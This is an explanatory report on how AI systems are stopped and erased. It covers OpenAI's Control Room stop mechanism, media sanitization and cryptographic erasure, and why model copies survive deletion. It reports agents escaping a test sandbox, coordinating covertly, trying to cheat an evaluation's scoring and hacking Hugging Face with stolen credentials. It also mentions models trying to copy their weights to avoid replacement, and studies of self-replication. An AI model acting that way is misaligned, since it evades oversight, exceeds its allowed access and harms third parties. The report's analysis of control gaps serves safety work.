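OpenAI placed the control in the inference engines because the inference code is more uniform and has far fewer versions than the workload code, which many separate teams write and change often (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). A stop mechanism in the workloads would depend on every team building it in correctly. With the check in the engine, a job stops receiving output even if it has a serious bug or ignores an instruction to quit.

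This design depends on every engine performing the check. OpenAI says it continuously uses agents and ordinary programs to search for engines launched without Control Room or with the check disabled, whether by accident or on purpose. This should catch a careless researcher, but it would not reach a copy of the weights on somebody else's chips. A stopped job's program might also try to register again as a new job, so the stop depends partly on how strictly OpenAI controls registration.

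If Control Room breaks down, or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It means that a fault in one service can halt research across the company, but also that nobody can restart a stopped job by crashing the service that stopped it. An attacker would instead have to make the service issue false permissions, which is probably harder. According to Diario TI, failing closed already applied to all research jobs with frontier models when OpenAI made its announcement, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining jobs within days.

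Control Room covers only research, so OpenAI would not use it to take ChatGPT offline. OpenAI says its systems for serving customers are more centralised and already have tools for withdrawing a model quickly, but it gave no times for them. All the figures for Control Room come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent test results, and no count of how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms. The mechanism is simple enough to make the 35-second claim plausible, but a test under attack would be better evidence.

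### The time it takes to decide

Control Room's maximum delay of 35 seconds begins when it receives an order, and people can take much longer to give one. In September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a gap in network filtering and queried an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitor (another model that reviews what the first one does) raised an alert within 15 minutes, and that a person began investigating three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

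OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, had already set out a rule for such cases. After a highest-priority alert, the company's safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was highest-priority, the run went on for five times as long as the rule allowed.

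Control Room can take a stop order directly from a monitoring system, which would remove the human delay when OpenAI trusts the monitor's output enough to act on it without human review. A monitor that is too sensitive will interrupt legitimate work, and one that is not sensitive enough will leave the decision to people who may hesitate. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers. After an earlier incident, the company said it was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if on-call staff failed to respond to an alert.

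### The Hugging Face incident

That earlier incident happened in July 2026, before OpenAI had Control Room. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, with some of the models' usual safeguards removed. Agents in the evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model the company had never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

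The research organisation METR independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that METR found about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unauthorised message board. METR also found that around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. They had originally aimed to cheat the evaluation's automatic scoring. An operator who found and stopped one of these agents would have left hundreds of others with access to the same shared notes and tools.

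| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19, 12:03 UTC | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems |
| 19, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents may be behind the attack on Hugging Face |
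| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 23 | By this date, OpenAI has reports that all jobs using the research model's family are shut down, and has locked down the weights |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the research model, and to its derivatives |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family |

Hugging Face contained the attack first. It could close the routes into its own systems, but it could not stop the agents and did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, ExploitGym kept running on OpenAI's machines until six days after the intrusion had ended. Reuters reporting, carried in The Standard's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, also describes OpenAI as unaware of its role until after Hugging Face's disclosure. An OpenAI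 spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. The company has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that judgement in hindsight, about a system that had not yet faced the attack.

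Responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a store in OpenAI's cloud systems, and gained administrator control over one of its computing clusters. Early the next day, responders stopped six groups of containers that the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from starting again and, at first, denied all outbound network access to jobs in the affected research environment. It paused frontier-model inference for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI combined these measures because no single method covered everything the agents had set up.

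The last three dates in the table show how hard it is to know when a stop is complete. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every job using the model family was shut down. Two days later it stopped all training and inference related to the main model, and four days after that it found another checkpoint still in use. This checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why the earlier search missed it. To shut down a whole family of models, a company needs a full list of the models and where each one runs.

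### What the agents left on other systems

Shutting down the models did not undo the changes they had made elsewhere. For example, agents had planted a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents kept them from sending more commands but would not remove the program. A program that needed no further commands could have kept causing harm after the models were shut down.

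Hugging Face closed both routes that the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and warned the company, which had already replaced two of them. The matching credentials helped the two companies realise that they might be investigating the same incident.

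The agents had also stored credentials and attack files in a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. OpenAI had to preserve these files as evidence and then have them removed from public view. It also reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised in its own systems and began to rebuild an entire cluster, along with the database and storage.

These measures could not undo all of the damage. Agents had downloaded private source code and put some private data in public repositories. Deleting a public copy prevents further downloads but does not remove any copies that strangers have already downloaded.

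### Containment and eradication

Specialists in incident response, the work of dealing with break-ins to computer systems, treat containment and eradication as separate stages. If a laptop has a virus, the security team first contains it by disconnecting the laptop from the office network. The team then eradicates the threat by deleting the virus, closing any accounts the intruder opened, replacing stolen passwords and repairing the flaw that let the intruder in. Only then does the team reconnect the laptop, because the virus could otherwise spread again.

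After an incident with an AI agent, there are two things to remove: whatever the agent left on the systems it entered, as in an ordinary break-in, and the agent itself, including the model behind it. Responders to a human intrusion usually have no access to the intruder, but a company whose own agent caused the damage holds the model's weights and can erase them. The two tasks are separate, so the company could clean every affected server and still have an agent that can run again, or erase the agent and leave the servers compromised.

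At OpenAI, the traces left by earlier agents were enough to revive an attack. The company's internal store of software packages failed on 4 July after heavy use by agents. Responders rebuilt it, closed one of the weaknesses that agents had exploited, and brought it back online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents were reaching the internet again. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Ending the original runs had stopped those particular agents, but any later agent that could read the same storage could continue their work.

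The researcher Ross Gruetzemacher applied the distinction between containment and eradication to AI in May 2026, two months before these events. He argued that lifting containment before eradication restores the original danger. If the operator only lifts the restrictions on a system, it can do everything it could do before. The rebuilt package store is a small example, since OpenAI put it back into service while it still had a weakness that agents could use.

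His argument is strongest when nothing else changes during a pause, but operators often use pauses to make changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures, worked on the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. OpenAI did not erase the model, but it restored access under somewhat different conditions.

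The pauses that followed the Hugging Face incident ended in a similar way. OpenAI reviewed research jobs one at a time, allowed some to resume under new controls, and required further changes to others. These controls did not prevent the September incident, in which a model in training contacted the outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

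The September incident only partly supports Gruetzemacher. It was much less serious than the July intrusion, and it was probably not the same system returning, because OpenAI had already locked away the model family mainly responsible for the July intrusion. But it shows the risk of relying on new barriers around capable models, because one of those barriers had a gap. A strict version of his rule could also require a company to contain a system forever, because the company may never be able to prove that every copy and trace is gone.

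Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after an export-control order, and later reversed the suspension. Whether reversing such a stop restores a danger depends on the reason for the stop. New limits on access can solve the problem if it was that certain people had access. But if the problem was what the models could do, returning them unchanged brings it back, unless the company has added safeguards or the government had overestimated the risk.

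OpenAI has kept the model family behind the July intrusion. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations, and began changing the keys that protect them. The family is contained but not eradicated, since anyone with access to that storage and the new keys could load the weights again.

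## Erasing weights and code from storage

To end the model family behind the July intrusion, OpenAI would have to make the weight files unrecoverable on every device that holds them, and the delete command does not make files unrecoverable.

### Deletion, overwriting and solid-state drives

A disk stores a file's contents in blocks, and an index records which blocks belong to which file. When a user deletes a file, the operating system normally removes its entry from the index and marks its blocks as free. Deleting the terabyte example model this way takes a moment, but its trillion parameters stay on the disk until other files overwrite them. Until then, recovery software can search the free blocks for them.

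Even part of a weight file may be useful. If new files overwrite 1% of a deleted one-terabyte weight file, 990 gigabytes of weights are left. An engineer could fill the gap with zeros or with numbers from a related model, then train the result further. How well this works would depend on where the gap falls, but it would probably cost far less than training from the beginning.

Programmers usually keep an AI's code in a version-control system, which saves every earlier version, so a file deleted from the current version remains in the history. Code files are also small, which makes a stray copy easy to overlook.

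Overwriting replaces the contents as well as the index entry. On a traditional hard disk, new data normally goes to the same physical place as the old. Some organisations used to overwrite data up to 39 times, using different patterns. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a July 2025 draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025).

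Solid-state drives need different treatment because their flash memory can't replace data in place. The drive has to erase a whole block of cells before it writes there again, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. The controller, a small processor inside the drive, therefore writes new data to fresh cells, updates its map of where data is stored, and erases the old cells later. If a user overwrites the weight file with zeros, the zeros may go to new cells while the weights stay in the old ones. Someone who reads the chips directly can still recover those weights, even though the computer can no longer reach them.

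These drives also contain more cells than the user can address. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which only 900 are addressable. The other 124 gigabytes may hold old user data, and ordinary write commands cannot target them.

In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Michael Wei and colleagues measured how much data survives erasure. They wrote recognisable patterns to drives, ran an erasure procedure, then took the drives apart and read the flash chips with their own hardware, which cost about $1,000 and bypassed the controller. When they overwrote single files on drives that used SATA, the usual connection at the time, between 4% and 75% of the contents remained. Overwriting the whole visible drive twice usually worked, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data after 20 passes.

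The team also examined the built-in erase commands of 12 drives. Eight drives reported support for the commonly used command, but one of them encrypted its contents, so the team could not check whether the data had been erased. Of the other seven, four erased their data reliably. Two failed under some conditions and correctly reported the failure. The last one reported success but left all of its data intact.

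The study is now dated, and its percentages may not hold for a terabyte file, since a drive has limited spare space where old blocks can survive. Standards have also improved. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2883, a standard for erasing storage. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization*, explains that a drive following the standard's stronger method must erase caches and internal buffers as well as the main storage, and must refuse all reads and writes until the erasure succeeds. Suhler chairs the IEEE group responsible for the standard and works for the drive maker KIOXIA.

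Users today still have to trust the controller's software, as they did with the drive that falsely reported success. *Sanitization* (Suhler, 2025) lists customers' doubts about an erasure: the drive's software may have a bug, an attacker may have altered that software, the tool that sends the command may be faulty, or the technician may have used the tool wrongly. Customers who can't settle these doubts may destroy the drive.

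### Clear, Purge and Destroy

On 26 September 2025, NIST released *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, SP 800-88 Revision 2), which replaced the 2014 edition. NIST's announcement defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the target data "infeasible for a given level of effort". A claim of complete termination needs the same qualification, and it could cite one of the standard levels of effort in the guidelines.

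| Method | What the operator does | What recovery it should defeat | The device afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites all the storage a user can address, or resets the device to its factory state | Simple recovery attempts through the device's normal connection | Usable |
| Purge | Uses dedicated commands to overwrite, erase blocks or destroy an encryption key, or applies a matched magnetic field to some magnetic media | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Potentially reusable |
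| Destroy | Melts, burns or otherwise breaks up the device | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Unusable |

An operator who clears a solid-state drive may leave weights in its spare cells. A buyer of the used drive would probably never find them, but a laboratory that removed the chips might. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a party such as a nation state can use the best laboratory techniques. States are also among the parties most likely to want a powerful model's weights, so Purge is the sensible minimum for erasing those weights.

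Purge and Destroy must both withstand the same level of effort to recover the data, but a destroyed device can't be used again. Destruction doesn't depend on the drive's software working correctly, but the pieces must be small enough to prevent recovery, and it creates waste. Magnets are unreliable because a field that erases an older hard disk may be too weak for a newer one, and it can ruin a solid-state drive's electronics while leaving the data in its chips.

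The 2014 edition of NIST SP 800-88 described techniques for particular kinds of device. The new edition removed nearly all of them and refers readers to IEEE 2883, specifications from the US National Security Agency, or another standard their organisation has approved. This is reasonable because storage technology changes faster than NIST revises its guidelines. However, a company that reports only that it followed SP 800-88 has not told an inspector which standard it used or which command it sent to each drive.

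In January 2026, Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard reported in *The Storage Security Shake-Up* that IEEE was revising its 2883 standard and preparing a separate one, IEEE 3406, with requirements for the two stronger methods. They also listed several unsettled questions, including what separates Clear from Purge.

Cloud storage limits the choice further. The provider decides which physical drives hold the data, and the customer can't send those drives an erase command or melt them. Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote in the draft that cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data, may be the only workable option. According to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, the final version also treats it as the only viable method for virtual storage. The method works only on data that was already encrypted when it reached the drives, so an AI developer has to plan for erasure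 before uploading any weights. IEEE guidance for cloud storage was still in development in January 2026.

A drive may hold several customers' files, or one company's weights alongside unrelated work. Erasing only the weights is riskier than erasing the whole drive. Drives replace failing blocks with spare ones, so part of the weight file may be in an area the operator doesn't think to erase. Dedicated erase commands also usually apply to the entire device. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer whole-device erasure where possible, but accept partial erasure when the alternative is none, for example when one customer stops using a shared drive that stays in the data centre.

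### Whether the command finished and whether the data are gone

The guidelines distinguish verification from validation, which people often treat as one check. In verification, the operator checks whether the operation finished successfully by looking at the tool's completion status, any error messages and the health of the drive. Validation determines whether the operation removed the target data, and it ends in a decision to accept the result or try a stronger method.

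An erasure can finish without an error, and so pass verification, but fail validation because the data is still there. Suppose a technician puts a solid-state drive holding the terabyte model into a machine that erases magnetic disks. The machine completes its cycle, but flash memory does not store data magnetically, so the weights are probably still in the chips. The same problem arises if the technician overwrites all 900 visible gigabytes of a drive that has 1,024 gigabytes of cells. The tool correctly reports that it finished, but 124 gigabytes may be unchanged.

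Revision 2 requires sampling a drive's contents to validate an erasure only if the organisation itself demands it. Suhler explains why reading a drive after erasure is less informative than it seems. Some erasure commands invalidate the error-correcting codes stored with the data, so every later attempt to read returns an error. After other operations, the controller treats blocks as unallocated, and a read command does not reach their physical contents. A drive can therefore return only zeros while old data remain in its cells.

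Newer drives can make the check more useful. The industry group behind NVMe, a common connection for solid-state drives, has approved a state that a drive enters after erasure, in which it returns the contents of its cells despite the errors. According to Suhler, repeated reads of the same place may give different results, because manufacturers don't want to expose how reliable their flash is. Such reads should be enough to show that no readable weight file remains in the areas the command can reach, but the check still depends on the controller to return what the cells hold.

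A company disposing of its own old drives can sensibly skip the sampling, since it has no reason to deceive itself. An inspector checking a developer's claim has more reason to do it. The inspector could also ask for the certificate that the guidelines recommend for each erased device, which records the serial number, method, technique, tool version, and who checked the result. Listing the location of backups is optional, but it may be the most important entry for a model's weights.

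An erasure certificate is a signed statement about one device, and other devices may hold unlisted copies. Chandramouli and colleagues listed "What constitutes 'proof' of sanitization?" as an open question even for a single drive. Suhler's IEEE group has considered a programme to certify that drives erase correctly. This would help with faulty controllers, but it would not stop owners from lying about what they had erased.

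### Destroying a 32-byte key

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. Suppose a company encrypts the terabyte weight file with a random 256-bit (32-byte) key before storing it. Without the key, the encrypted file looks like random noise, and no inference software can run it.

A hard disk that writes 250 megabytes per second needs about 67 minutes to overwrite a terabyte, and over 22 hours to overwrite a 20-terabyte disk. If the weights are encrypted, destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, regardless of the disk's size. The encrypted weights remain in storage, including any fragments in spare cells, but are unreadable without the key.

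Someone who wants the weights back must now guess the key. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. Even a 128-bit key, which BitRaser says is the minimum strength in the final guidelines, has about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would take over 5 trillion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key.

This calculation assumes that the key is truly random and the encryption is sound. If a faulty generator could produce only 2^40 different keys, a computer testing a billion keys per second would try them all in about 18 minutes. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore tell buyers to ask how a drive generates its keys and whether a laboratory has validated the encryption.

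Destroying the key also requires care, because the key is itself data on a storage device. If ordinary software overwrites a key on a solid-state drive, the drive may write the new value to fresh cells and leave the old key behind, as it can with the weights. A well-built self-encrypting drive avoids this problem. It encrypts everything a user writes, and its controller can reach the exact cells that hold the key, which encryption software often can't do.

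Even the controller may encounter a damaged cell. The draft includes a sample statement about an imaginary drive, which manufacturers can adapt. If this drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite the location, continues, and reports success if the rest of the operation succeeds. An inspector would want to know whether a real drive does the same, because a surviving 32-byte key could let someone decrypt the entire terabyte.

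A copy of the key kept outside the drive has the same effect. Companies often back up their keys or leave copies with a trusted third party, known as escrow, so that they don't lose their data if a device fails. Anyone who has the encrypted file and one of these copies can read the file again. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erasure for a backed-up device unless the organisation is highly confident about where the outside keys went and how their holders managed them.

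Many drives use two layers of keys. A media key encrypts the data, and a wrapping key encrypts the media key. Destroying the wrapping key makes the data unreadable if no other usable copy of the media key exists. But if the drive derives its wrapping key from a password, anyone who remembers the password may be able to recreate the key.

A large drive may also have many media keys. The 2025 revision of an IEEE encryption standard recommends using one key for no more than 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) and sets a hard limit of 256 tebibytes. Chandramouli and colleagues explain that encrypting very large amounts of data with one key makes that key easier to discover. The example model would just fit within the recommended amount. A 30-terabyte drive would need 28 keys to follow the recommendation, and whoever erases the drive would have to destroy all of them.

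Cryptographic erasure fails if an unencrypted copy of the weights remains, even if every key is gone. If the company saved the weights before turning on encryption, old storage blocks may still contain them in unencrypted form, and NIST advises against relying on the method in that case. A self-encrypting drive also decrypts data for any authorised program that reads it, so if a researcher copies the weights to another disk, the first drive's key does not protect the copy.

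One newer design encrypts files with keys stored on a separate machine. That machine supplies the keys when the drive needs them, and the drive holds them only while it has power. The company could end access to a single model on many shared drives by deleting one key from that machine. But Suhler asks how anyone could prove that all copies of the key are gone.

If a developer and a court each hold half of the encryption key to a model preserved as evidence, either can make the encrypted copy unreadable by destroying its half. This would suit the final step after an investigation, because the court could destroy its half rather than rely on the developer's claim to have erased a terabyte file. But either side could also destroy the evidence early, so the court might want a sealed backup of the developer's half, which would later need to be destroyed too.

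### Weights that are already in memory

Destroying an encryption key does not stop a running instance. Accelerators usually work on decrypted weights, so a loaded model can keep answering questions, and an engineer with access to the server could save its weights to a new, unencrypted file. The main memory may also contain the key. The operator should stop every instance and clear any weights cached in memory before treating the key's destruction as final.

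Cutting the power clears volatile memory, but not instantly. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), J. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips kept readable data for seconds after losing power at room temperature, and for minutes or longer when cold. In chips cooled to about −50 °C, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes. The researchers recovered encryption keys from this leftover data.

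An attacker has to reach the machine almost immediately, and newer hardware makes the attack harder. Some servers encrypt their main memory, and many AI accelerators have memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't easily remove it. Leaving a guarded machine off at room temperature for several minutes removes most of the risk.

### Filling a device to prove that it is empty

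An inspector may trust neither the operator nor the drive's own report. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to deal with an untrusted device in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). Their method is meant for small devices, such as sensors, that have no special security hardware and may carry hidden malicious code.

In the simplest version, a verifier sends the device a string of random bits exactly as long as its writable memory. The device stores the string and sends it back. If every bit is correct, the device had no room for anything else, so its old contents are gone.

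Counting the possible replies shows why this works. If the memory holds n bits and the device secretly keeps s bits of old data, the n − s bits left for the random string can take 2^(n−s) different values. The reply depends only on what is in memory, so the device can give at most 2^(n−s) different replies. The verifier chose the string at random from 2^n possibilities, so the chance of a correct reply is at most 2^(n−s) ÷ 2^n, or 2^(−s).

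A device that keeps 10 bits has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. One that keeps a 128-bit key has less than 1 chance in 10^38, and a device hiding gigabytes of weights has no realistic chance. The string has to be random because a device could store a trillion zeros as a short description and use the remaining space for the weights.

Returning the whole string is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short code calculated from its entire memory. The key for this calculation is the last bits of the string, so the device can't start until the whole string has arrived. This version relies on the cryptography as well as the counting argument.

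The argument holds only if the verifier knows the device's full capacity. If a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of cells and the verifier fills only the 900 that a user can address, the drive can pass and still hold 124 gigabytes of old data, enough for a 60-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. A verifier can't fill the spare cells through the normal connection, so the manufacturer would have to provide access to them and report the drive's capacity truthfully.

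A server has many other places to hide data. It might have 30 terabytes of drives, 2 terabytes of main memory and eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. If the verifier fills the drives first and the main memory afterwards, the terabyte model can be moved to main memory and then back to the drives. The verifier therefore has to fill all of this storage at once, along with the small chips that hold the server's start-up software. Sending nearly 33 terabytes over a link that carries 1.25 gigabytes per second would take about seven hours.

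The device also must not receive outside help. If it can reach another computer, it can forward the random string there, keep the weights, and fetch the string when the verifier asks. Perito and Tsudik assumed that the device could communicate only with the verifier during the test. An inspector could come close to this by disconnecting the server's other cables and blocking radio signals. A strict time limit would also help, because fetching terabytes from elsewhere takes time.

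The method is therefore most convincing for a simple device that the inspector can examine and isolate. Its result applies only to that device at the time of the test, and somebody could later copy the weights back from another disk.

### Machine unlearning leaves a model running

People sometimes use "deletion" for a different process, machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data but keeps the model. Suppose a hospital withdraws one patient's records from a company's diagnostic model. The company wants the model to behave as if it had never been trained on them.

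In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) define unlearning as exact if training on all the data and then unlearning the records produces each possible model with the same probability as training without those records from the start. Unlearning is approximate if the probabilities are only close.

An exact method called SISA trains several smaller models on separate portions of the data and combines their answers. Each portion enters training in stages, and the company saves a copy of the model after every stage. To remove a record, the company deletes the copies made after that record entered and retrains from the last copy saved before it. Removing records this way was about 2.5 to 4.6 times as fast as retraining everything. SISA also creates many more saved models, and the company would have to erase all of them to terminate the system.

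Unlearning could remove a dangerous skill and leave the rest of the model useful, which may be preferable to terminating the model. But the original weights still contain the skill until someone erases them. Weng and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could copy its model, remove data from the copy, and keep serving customers from the original.

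## Why a system can survive the deletion of its original

A company can erase a model's weights so well that no laboratory could recover them, keep a certificate for every drive, and still not have ended the model. To get from "we deleted the files" to "the system is gone", the company needs four premises:

1. The system is its files.
2. The company knows every place where those files are.
3. It can reach every one of those places.
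4. Nobody can rebuild the files from whatever is left.

If all four are true, the system is gone. If any one of them is false, it may survive.

### Testing the premises

The premise that a system is its files is nearly true of a model, apart from instances already loaded in memory, but false of an agent, which can continue on another model as long as its notes and passwords still work. People who think switching off is enough are right about any system whose influence depends on people accepting its output, because such a system has only the authority people give it. If a bank loses confidence in the model that approves its loans and installs another, the old model approves no more loans, even if somebody abroad has a copy. Switching off is not enough for an agent that uses stolen passwords, because nobody gave it that authority.

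A company relies on its records to know where all the files are. OpenAI found another checkpoint of the model family behind the Hugging Face intrusion six days after it received reports that every job using the family had been shut down. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that organisations should list the AI models in their important business processes, along with the providers, data and systems connected to them. He wants the list to help businesses cope with a sudden shutdown, but a company without one would also struggle to identify what to delete.

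A missing copy of a very large model is likely to sit idle, because few places could run it. The terabyte example needs at least 13 accelerators, and most machines of that kind are in data centres with known owners. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that self-replication by something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos is "not currently feasible" because of the resources it needs. This scarcity of hardware is the usual argument that a missing file matters little, but it is a weaker reason to call the model terminated, since the file fits on a portable drive and whoever has the drive can rent accelerators.

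People may know where a copy is and still be unable to delete it. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI smarter than people would hide its plans until it had escaped. By the time its operators noticed, it could be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. The argument depends on an AI that wants to escape, can conceal this, and can break out unnoticed, and nobody has shown all three in one system. But a copy can be out of reach without any of them, for instance when a foreign company has downloaded the weights legally and wants to keep them.

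The best counterargument is that every computer has an owner, and most owners want intruders off their machines. The owner of a data centre can end a program remotely or, if that fails, send someone to cut the power. Responders would therefore normally have help from the owners of hijacked machines, but not from an owner who profits from running the copy. *If Anyone Builds It* applies the same worry to developers, who would lose revenue by switching off a popular model.

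The last premise, that nobody can rebuild the files, becomes less likely to hold over time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the cost of developing a system with a fixed level of capability has historically fallen quickly. If the computing needed halved every year, the training run that takes 290 days on 10,000 accelerators today would take about 36 days on the same machines in three years, and more organisations could afford it.

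A defender of deletion can accept this and still argue that delay is useful. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users being able to get it cheaply. AISI was writing about safeguards on leading models, but deleting a dangerous model could create a similar gap, during which software companies could repair flaws that the model could exploit. The company that deleted the model would then be claiming only to have delayed the capability's return, which is easier to defend than claiming to have ended it.

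### Who holds the copies

The premises are a good fit for a large new model that has never left its developer's servers, but a poor fit for one that thousands of people have downloaded. The table groups copies by how they were made.

| Kind of copy | Who could delete it | Would an order to the developer reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas and backups | The developer | Yes, though some backups may have to expire first |
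| Copies at cloud companies | The cloud company | Usually, through the developer's contract |
| Downloaded open weights | Each person who has them | No |
| Stolen weights | The thief, or police who seize the device | No, unless the thief has only an encrypted copy |
| Derivatives | Whoever holds them | Only the ones the developer holds |
| Copies the system made | The owner of each machine | Only on the developer's own machines |

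A replica is a live duplicate that keeps files available when a drive or a building fails. When an engineer deletes the original, the storage system normally deletes its replicas as well. A backup is a copy from an earlier date that is meant to survive such a deletion in case it was a mistake. Some backup services offer a lock that prevents anyone, including the administrator, from deleting a copy before a set date. The lock protects companies from criminals who erase data and demand a ransom, but a developer under an order to delete might have to wait for it to expire. If the backup is encrypted, destroying the encryption key would be quicker.

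Many developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies, which run the weights on their own machines and may make backups. The developer can demand deletion under the contract, but the cloud company's staff have to carry it out. Court orders generally bind the parties they name and the people who act for them or knowingly help them, so an order that names both companies is safer than relying on the developer to pass on the instruction. If the cloud company keeps copies in another country, a court there may have to agree too.

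Fully deleting an open-weight model would require everyone who downloaded it to delete their copy. An order to the developer or the hosting website can stop new downloads from that source, but it doesn't remove existing copies. AISI points out that nobody can patch weaknesses in released weights either, because the developer no longer hosts them. A licence could require users to delete a model on request, and large companies would probably comply. However, the developer has no full list of users to ask, and anyone who kept the file could share it again.

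A thief is even less likely to obey, and the developer may not know about the theft. The developer has one way to disable a stolen copy without finding it. If the thief took only encrypted weights, destroying every copy of the key makes the stolen file unreadable too.

Derivatives are easy to overlook because fine-tuning or compressing a model produces a new file with a different name and contents. A fine-tuned model saved as a complete set of weights runs without the original. But many people save only the changes, in a file that may be less than a hundredth of the original's size. Deleting every copy of the original makes that file useless, unless someone also has the complete fine-tuned model. They could then subtract the changes from the complete model to recover the original, apart from small rounding errors.

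A distilled model works without its parent once training is over. Anyone with a large collection of the parent's saved answers could even train an imitation after the last copy of the parent was gone. A deletion order that covers derivatives has to name the people who hold them, because the original developer usually can't delete a customer's files and may never have heard of the customer's own customers.

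### Copies that a system makes of itself

A copy that an AI made on a stranger's computer would be the hardest to reach by legal order, since the owner probably wouldn't know it was there. Two groups have tested how close models are to making such a copy. On 11 simplified self-replication tasks, the best success rate AISI measured rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but it found models weak at the later stages and unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit Palisade Research, reported that open-weight models copied themselves in 0 to 33% of the runs they did not refuse, and that closed models copied an open model's weights in 0 to 81%. The researchers had chosen the target machines in advance, and all were undefended test machines with suitable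 GPUs.

The 81% rate is for a closed model copying an open model's weights, which does not make the closed model any harder to delete. To become harder to delete, it would first have to get its own weights off its developer's servers, which the Palisade study did not test. The open models' 33% rate is more worrying, but their weights are already public, so a deletion order could not have removed them.

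These rates also measure only what models can do when given the task. Air and colleagues note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. In other researchers' tests, models have sometimes tried to copy their weights, for example after learning that they would be replaced.

There are few reports of AI systems copying themselves to other machines outside tests. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, as saying in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this "in the wild" with a locally run language model. The security company Symantec later found an agent built to take over exposed AI systems, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, but that was a case of hijacking models other people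 were running, not of a model copying its own weights.

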